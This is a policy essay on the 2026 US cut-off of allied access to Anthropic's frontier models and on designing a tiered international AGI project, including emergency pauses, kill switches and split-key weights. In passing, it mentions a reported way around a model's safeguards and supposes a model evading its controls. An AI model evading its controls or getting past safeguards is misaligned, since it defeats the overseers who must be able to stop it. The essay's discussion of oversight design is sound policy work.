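The legal basis was also new. Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power it claimed in the letter. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing partly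 that the department had exceeded its authority. If the older view is right, American export law lets Washington stop a company from sending weights abroad but not from letting foreigners use a model remotely.

### Were the Five Eyes exempt?

SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order explicitly covered citizens of allied states. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one.

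A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of large democracies, would be "completely illogical". The blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted part of that story. Both sources are unnamed, but the German broadcaster DW also reported that the Americans had rejected the request.

*US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, a Head Topics repost of an Australian newspaper story, reports that Australia's security agencies also could not work with Mythos at first, and neither could Australians doing AI work in the United States. It says the bar lasted a couple of months, but Anthropic's dates imply a shorter period. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, criticised his country's dependence on American models. The wording of the order allowed no exception for New Zealand.

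Read literally, the order even covered a British official embedded at the NSA, who could have kept reading American intercepts but would have lost access to a chatbot that had been on general release three days earlier.

Outside the core, the EU had the strongest grounds for complaint. Chatham House says that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost the offer days later. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the order also cut off the EU's cyber-security agency, ENISA. The Commission then had to negotiate with the White House for access it had already arranged with Anthropic. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access.

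At their summit in France from 15 to 17 June, the G7 leaders discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). The G7 includes Britain and Canada but not Australia or New Zealand, so a scheme limited to its members would have left out two of the Five Eyes.

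### From a list to general release

A second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. Chatham House noted that the more than 100 companies and agencies on the list of partners were all American. On the same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

The letter made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. Foreign staff of the listed organisations could use Mythos 5, and so could Anthropic's own foreign staff. A Canadian working for a listed American company therefore had access that Canada's cyber agency could not get without a licence.

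Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide again, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected users. Anthropic and the government resumed work on extending Mythos 5 to international partners. Axios reported that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again.

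### What the five said together

The Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint warning about AI on 22 June, during the ban. Digital Policy Alert's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued statement on cyber risks* (2026) lists the signals-intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand among them. Axios' *Global AI wars* quotes their forecast of AI able to cripple governments and businesses: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They urged boards and executives to check that their defences would work during a real incident and to use AI deliberately to strengthen them, at a time when four of the five governments were cut off from two of the strongest tools for doing so.

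In August the interior and security ministers of the same five countries met in Sydney. In their communiqué, *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (Australian Department of Home Affairs, 2026), they committed to work more closely with industry, including by "enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cyber security. They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from national AI emergency exercises.

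After what happened in June, the words about timely access look like a response to the allies' complaint, but they are weak. The communiqué does not define "timely" or say whose access it means, and the United States did not promise to consult the others before blocking a model. These ministers also oversee borders and policing rather than export controls, which belong to the Commerce Department.

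### Britain's testers

AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. This early access has no formal link to the Five Eyes, and it depends on the developers being free to honour the agreements.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. NDTV Profit's syndicated story *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites an earlier Bloomberg report that Anthropic had not shared its latest Mythos model with AISI and had not explained why. AISI partly supported this in a letter published that month, which said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never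 confirmed that AISI had lost access more generally.

In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. In his speech he gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles.

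Britain also had something to offer, since American developers benefit from the tests run by AISI, which NDTV Profit describes as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the leading models. Sweden's cables gave it a similar advantage with the NSA. Without an account from the American side, nobody can say how much Britain's access was due to the quality of the tests and how much to the lobbying.

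In the same month, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*, they agreed to exchange information on frontier capabilities and testing methods, explore staff exchanges, and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. The United States is not a party to the agreement.

### Countries again, this time for chips

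On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department resumed grading countries for access to AI hardware. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials see a higher risk of diversion from those countries. Singapore and Thailand face this requirement even though they helped to found the NSA's Pacific group, an outer circle for sharing intelligence.

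The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides substantial computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed states. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a developer would use to train a leading model. Because the licence applies to the chips, the department can restrict remote use without arguing that remote use is itself an export.

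### Do the tiers follow Five Eyes lines?

| Arrangement | Kind of tier | Who drew the line | The other four core members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Country | US government | In the top tier with 14 other allies |
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | Organisation | Anthropic | No known priority |
| OpenAI's cyber programme, April 2026 | Organisation and capability | OpenAI | Early briefings, then ordinary vetting |
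| Order of 12 June 2026 | Country | US government | Barred with all other foreigners |
| Letter of 26 June 2026 | Organisation | US government | None of their organisations on the list |
| Reported hold on new models, September 2026 | Country | US government | British testers had to wait |

Only OpenAI's briefings singled out the Five Eyes, and the members' head start was short. By 1 July the EU was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, a newer OpenAI model, according to a Commission spokesman quoted by Axios. In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, was still arguing that Australia and the other core allies should have priority.

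The Five Eyes countries do act as a group when they exchange information about AI, such as warnings, lessons from exercises and sensitive reports. This is probably because warnings are far easier to share safely than models.

The NSA controls its intercepts and can promise them to a partner for decades, but frontier models belong to companies with customers all over the world, and Washington controls access to them only when it intervenes. No equivalent of the 1946 agreement makes sharing AI models the default, so in June 2026 the allies had to make a case for being included.

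RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what those denied access can do about it. The disclosure rules for American intelligence reports at least partly settle these questions, with provisions such as deadlines and written reasons for a refusal. Starmer had no comparable procedure to use. The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, giving the Commission's AI Office published legal powers to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them.

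### The security case and the complaint of dependence

*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit these models. An American company, which news reports identified as Amazon, had told senior officials about a way around the safeguards. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, says the method gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

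Users with hosted access to a model could copy its abilities by training their own models on its answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude through thousands of accounts. More foreign users would mean more accounts to watch.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, and no independent body has published a judgement. According to DW, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter against the ban because it took strong tools away from the people defending networks.

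Even if the flaw was as bad as officials feared, nationality was a poor basis for restricting access. The order, as written, would have let any American keep using a model with broken safeguards while barring the British scientists who had helped to test them. An enemy agent could have used an American's account as easily as a Canadian's. The security case is much stronger for vetting organisations and for keeping the least restricted versions from the general public. It might also justify a short suspension for everyone while the developer fixed the flaw. David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, understood the American caution about powerful tools but still wanted Australia to be first in line.

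The allies complained mainly about dependence. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), Carney urged countries to diversify and said of the ban, "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this." The Next Web reported that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain had already built Fable 5 into their work when access stopped without warning. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help design the controls instead of having them imposed. Chatham House objected that shutting out allied governments and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence everyone would need in a crisis.

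Regaining access did not settle the complaint, and several governments had begun to back models of their own. When Bloomberg asked Narayan in October how long Britain's renewed access would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident the testing would go ahead.

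## Would a tiered AGI project hold its members?

A government deciding whether to join a tiered AGI project would have to judge how good its access would be and how long it would last. Narayan raised the same doubts about Britain's testing. Outer members would probably join and stay if their access were dependable and far better than anything else they could get. The published proposals cover who belongs in the core in more detail than how to make everyone else's access dependable.

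### Proposals with an inner and an outer circle

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sketched two circles of countries in "IV. The Project", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The United States would lead a close alliance of democracies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He modelled this alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them. In exchange, they would agree not to build their own and accept limits on uses with military potential.

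Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts allies into three tiers. The tiers reflect how much each state pays, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for subcontracts and how early it gets the aircraft. In the AI partnership, the US government would have the greatest access and would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who would have no votes. Allies could state their preferences before joining, object afterwards, and withdraw.

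The most detailed plan comes from Forethought, a research organisation, which describes it as work in progress. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes as its model Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. It has four levels:

- **Founding members:** the Five Eyes plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips.
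- **Other members:** states and large companies that buy shares and accept the rules, though companies get no votes.
- **Non-members in good standing:** states that refrain from training the largest models without permission and from attacking members. They get cheap, restricted hosted access and a share of the profits.
- **Everyone else:** states that Forethought would shut out of AI-related trade.

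Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four countries because they have something they could withhold. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the United States would run the project from day to day, and the other eight countries would have real influence over only a few decisions.

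No tiered AGI project exists yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), which checks the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, found that no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed by May 2026. The Quebec Agreement is also a discouraging model for a junior partner. Belfield points out that Britain and Canada mainly handed over research and scientists, had no say in decisions, and could not get the bomb from the Americans after the war. In 1946, the same year Britain and the United States signed their signals-intelligence agreement, Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear sharing, even with Britain.

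### The case for tiers

Most states may be able to take part only if the project is tiered. Belfield rated an allied project as less feasible than a private or an American one, and a project that gave every member equal rights would be less feasible still, because Washington would have little reason to accept it. New Zealand could not build a frontier model alone and has few chips or engineers to trade for a full share. Under Forethought's plan, even a non-member could buy access if it agreed not to train models with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, and a state that would never have trained one anyway would give up almost nothing by agreeing.

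Limiting who holds the weights also makes theft much less likely, because there are fewer places to steal them from. Belfield accepts that allies could add to the risk of espionage, and he would put the computers in the United States under American guard. His example of a spy is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British citizen who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. But several other atomic spies were Americans, so the protection comes more from having fewer sites and fewer people with access than from excluding any nationality.

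A small core can also decide faster. If a test suggests that a model is evading its controls, the project cannot wait for fourteen cabinets to agree. This is a much stronger reason to let the core stop work than to let it start work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can trigger. A joint project could give every member that right and require wider agreement only to resume. Members might abuse this right to gain leverage, so each pause would need a short time limit.

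### What a partner gains by joining

A state should join if what it expects to get from the project, after paying its contribution, is worth more than its best alternative. If *V* is the value of access, *p* the chance that access continues, *C* the contribution and *A* the alternative, the condition is:

*pV* − *C* > *A*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a partner values access at 100, gives up 20 to contribute, and values the alternative at 40. If access has a 90% chance of continuing, the partner expects 90 − 20 = 70, which is more than 40, so it joins. At 50%, it expects 30 and is better off outside. It breaks even at (40 + 20) ÷ 100, or 60%.

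Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters:

| Situation | Reliability the partner needs |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60% |
| The alternative improves from 40 to 60 | 80% |
| Losing access costs the partner an extra 50, because its hospitals and agencies have come to depend on the model | 73% |
| The partner has already paid and cannot get its money back | 40% |

The last row shows why a partner might stay in a project that it would no longer join. Once it has paid, it compares only the future value of its access with the alternative. Founders would therefore have an incentive to ask for the money early, and partners would be wise to pay in instalments.

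Joining can also weaken a member's alternative to staying. Forethought proposes that members ban frontier training outside the project, so a partner might close its own laboratory and find, in a dispute five years later, that the value of its alternative had fallen from 40 to 10. Norway was in a better position with the NSA because it had kept its own means of collecting intelligence.

A government tends to cut a partner's access when the two are quarrelling or when a new model alarms the government, and the partner may then need the model most. The share of days with access is therefore a poor measure of reliability. By that measure, the American order of June 2026, which cut foreigners off from two models for 18 days, suggests a reliability of about 95% over a year. Contributing to a project does not guarantee continued access. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme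 for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had helped to pay for the aircraft and Turkish firms made parts for it.

The calculation assumes that a state is free to choose whichever option offers it more, which is only partly true. Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence and might accept poor terms to avoid offending it. In the formula, the risk of giving offence lowers the value of staying out.

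### What sets the alternative

The cheapest alternative to membership is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives two estimates of how far these models trail closed ones: three months for certain capabilities, and more than six months for released models generally. Both may understate the gap that matters to a government, because they leave out any stronger model that a company has kept from general release.

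The main advantage of an open model is that nobody can take it back. If it is worth 45 to a state and costs 5 to run, the state gets the 40 in the example with almost no risk of losing it. The same paper warns that licences can forbid some uses, as Meta's Llama licence forbids most military uses, and that governments will press developers to stop publishing once open models become dangerous enough. If publishing stopped, existing copies would still work, but they would lose value as frontier models improved.

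The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his 28 co-authors favour a project of mid-sized states that excludes both the United States and China. Their own figures show how hard that would be. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other six members of the G7 together had 79,000, roughly a fourteenth as much. They expect a leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion, though they advise caution about these projections. They hope talent will help close the gap, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left home decades ago and have no plans to return.

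The economics are more encouraging. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the same case, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. States could share the cost of training and each run the model at home, so no member could cut off another. Suppose such a project's model would be worth 80, with 95% reliability and a contribution of 30. A member would gain 46, slightly more than from open models, and the American-led project would then need a reliability of 66% to compete. But if the mid-sized project had only an even chance of producing a competitive model, the gain would fall to 8. The states' ability to build a competitive model therefore matters much more than their trust in one another. Belfield calls an allied project without the Americans "very much a second-best alternative", though one credible enough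 to give the allies some leverage.

The United States could also obstruct it. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying advanced chips. American companies sell many of these chips, and the US government already requires licences to export them to some countries.

Governments have started to fund alternatives on a much smaller scale. In October 2026 Canada announced that it would invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the AI company Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. The private investors include Nvidia, so the venture is not fully independent of American suppliers. Canada and Germany also promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory for safer AI, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). Together, the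 two sums would not cover the $2.8 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run in 2027.

Diplomatic cooperation among middle powers has gone further than joint building. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Norway and Finland led a group of 20 countries and the EU that called for controls on frontier models, and that Britain had not signed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can together preserve some freedom of choice even though none can match the United States or China alone. A tiered project would not have to offer much to compete with that modest goal. Cohere's head of government affairs told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". A state could follow that policy from inside a tiered project.

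The last alternative is a rival bloc. China's World AI Cooperation Organization was still a proposal in June 2026. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts it with Western clubs whose members must share democratic values. The Chinese body would be open to states with any political system and would focus on access and development. Joining would hardly tempt Canada or the Netherlands, because it would put their alliances at risk. It could appeal to a state that a Western project had placed in a low tier, though hosted access from China would raise the same worry that a foreign owner could cut it off.

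The partners have different alternatives to membership, so a single offer will not keep them all in the project. The Netherlands can also hurt the core members by leaving, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories need. Countries in that position can demand better terms than countries that contribute only money.

### Objections to tiers

The core of the project might stop needing its partners once it built AGI. Aschenbrenner claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Forethought thinks the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. If either is right, the outer members' right to leave will protect them least once the core has AGI, which is when they will need it most. The NSA's partners have never faced this problem, because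 the agency needed new intercepts from Norway every year.

Forethought replies that a coalition is safer than the United States acting alone, because each member will fear domination by the others and insist on checks. A state that stayed out would face the same powerful country with no say in the project. This is convincing if the Americans will build AGI regardless. It is less convincing for states whose machines or researchers are essential to the project. Those states should get their protections in writing before they contribute. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power* disputes the premise that superintelligence will inevitably become a weapon that makes one country untouchable, and recommends sharing its benefits and even some control with rivals. Nobody can settle that question now, but a partner that wrongly dismissed the risk of domination might be unable to recover.

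Another objection is that the terms of an AGI project could not stay secret. Few people in the partners' governments knew what the NSA gave and received, which protected unequal bargains from criticism. An AGI project would need funding from parliaments and new power stations for its data centres, and Belfield expects extensive public debate in several countries. Aschenbrenner also thinks the project shouldn't be as secret as the Manhattan Project, which kept even the vice president uninformed.

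Governments do accept unequal terms in public, however. The F-35 program's tiers are public, and votes in the International Monetary Fund partly reflect what members pay. The middle tier of the Diffusion Rule caused more resentment, probably because a foreign government assigned the ranks without negotiation. A project that tied rank to contributions and security standards would be easier to defend to voters.

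Outer members would also struggle to check whether the core's model was safe. They would bear some of the risk of an accident but could see only a restricted version of the model and a summary of the tests. Oversight inside the core would not solve this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject the training of new models, but that power would come from Congress. An outer member such as Norway would have to trust a body that answered to American law. The best response is to give outer members their own inspectors. The core could do this without sharing the weights, since testers can do useful work with hosted access.

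Finally, excluding countries could speed up a race. *Against Aschenbrenner* contends that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring about the dangerous world it predicts. Belfield replies that rivals would fear an allied project less than an American one, because a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack while persuading allies and companies to join in. The project could also show rivals redacted risk assessments. Forethought would go further by inviting China to join as a non-founding member and offering benefits even to states that stayed out.

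The participation formula suggests that such offers will win over small states but not China, the main rival. If China thought there was a 20% chance that American-hosted access would continue, free access that would be worth 100 if guaranteed would be worth only 20 to it. China's own programme is surely worth more. So the outer tiers might reduce the number of competitors, but the project would still need a separate agreement with China to slow the race.

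### Safeguards for outer members

A treaty could guarantee partners hosted access at a stated quality of service, with notice and written reasons before any reduction. Slowing the service without notice would then be a breach, which a partner could prove if it kept its own measurements. The host government could still order the service shut off, and American courts will apply an act of Congress over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it.

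The core could make its promise more believable by depositing funds with a neutral bank, which would pay a partner 30 if its access ended. At 50% reliability, the partner would expect 50 + 15 − 20 = 45 instead of 30, and it would join. The core could block the payment only by controlling the bank, but the money would not replace a cyber defence that had stopped working.

Forethought would put half the project's computing power in partner countries outside the United States. It would also give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, to stop the Americans from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The switches let a partner halt the system but not use it. The Americans could defeat them by copying the weights to a data centre without a switch. A hacker or an angry member could also use a switch to stop everyone's work.

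Belfield prefers to train the models in the United States because scattered sites cost more, are harder to secure and slow the work down. In one experiment he cites, spreading the training of a small model across sites made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. But he considers letting a licensed company or agency in each partner country hold the finished weights, under international monitoring like that used for nuclear fuel, to prevent copying. This is the best safeguard against a cut-off because the model would keep running after a quarrel, though the core could still withhold newer versions and spare chips.

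The partner could also abuse the arrangement by ordering the licensed body to hand over the file. The comparison with nuclear fuel is weak here, because inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, while copying a file leaves the original in place.

**Weights that need several states' consent.** In Forethought's plan, each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. A standard way to do something similar is to encrypt the file and divide the key. Imagine that the key is a number, and someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number. Each state receives one other point on the line. Any two states can redraw the line and read off the key, but one state alone learns nothing, because lines through its point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six states out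 of nine, the founders would use a curve that only six points can fix:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key, the other coefficients are random, and each state holds the value of *f* at a different *x*.

This works well for a file in storage. But a computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may then be able to copy them. The weights also exist unencrypted on the machines that train the model, so the country hosting the training could keep a copy, and no later vote would matter. Forethought proposes the arrangement only "if technically feasible", and it would need hardware that never exposes the weights to its owner, even during training.

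Audit rights would let inspectors test the model, read the logs and confirm that partners were getting the version they had paid for. Inspectors would also need to detect unannounced training. Belfield describes a proposal for sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The check reveals nothing about the content of the work. The core could defeat it by using chips missing from the inspectors' register. The core could also hide results by calling them another state's secrets, unless the founding agreement cleared the inspectors in advance to see them.

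Existing commitments are weaker. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a declaration agreeing to some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the declaration as non-binding. The signatories plan a public collection of risk assessments in a common format, which outer members could use to compare models but not to challenge a company's omissions.

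Partners would have no votes in Belfield's proposal. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions, while major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The two-thirds vote requirement protects partners less than it seems to, because companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23% and the project counted only the states' votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68%, which is more than two-thirds.

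The better protection is the rule that six of the nine founders would have to agree to a major decision. The Five Eyes could not pass one alone, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could block one together. States that joined later would have no such veto.

Much also depends on which decisions count as major. The list in Forethought's draft treaty includes releasing weights, choosing when to deploy a model and judging whether a non-member is in good standing. It does not mention ending a current member's hosted access, although the entry on enforcing the agreements might cover it. Outer members should want that decision listed explicitly. Even then, the United States could ignore a vote it had lost if it controlled the computers, so votes also need physical safeguards.

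With **published criteria for moving inward**, a partner could see what it had to do to get better access, such as meeting a security standard or contributing a certain amount of computing power. This gives it a reason to stay when its present terms are poor. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of promotion to access worth 140. The expected value of joining rises from 100 to 110, and the reliability it needs falls from 60% to about 55%. The bank deposit would help more, lowering the figure to 43%.

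The core could get around published criteria by raising the standard each time a partner came close, or by adding a final test of "trust" that nobody could measure. To prevent this, the agreement could fix the standard for several years at a time, have outside assessors judge applications, and require a vote of all members to reject a state that had passed. Core members would be giving up some control over who joins them, which the Five Eyes have never done. The project could make this easier to accept by giving partners access to one asset at a time, so that a state with secure data centres could qualify to run an older model without joining the research.
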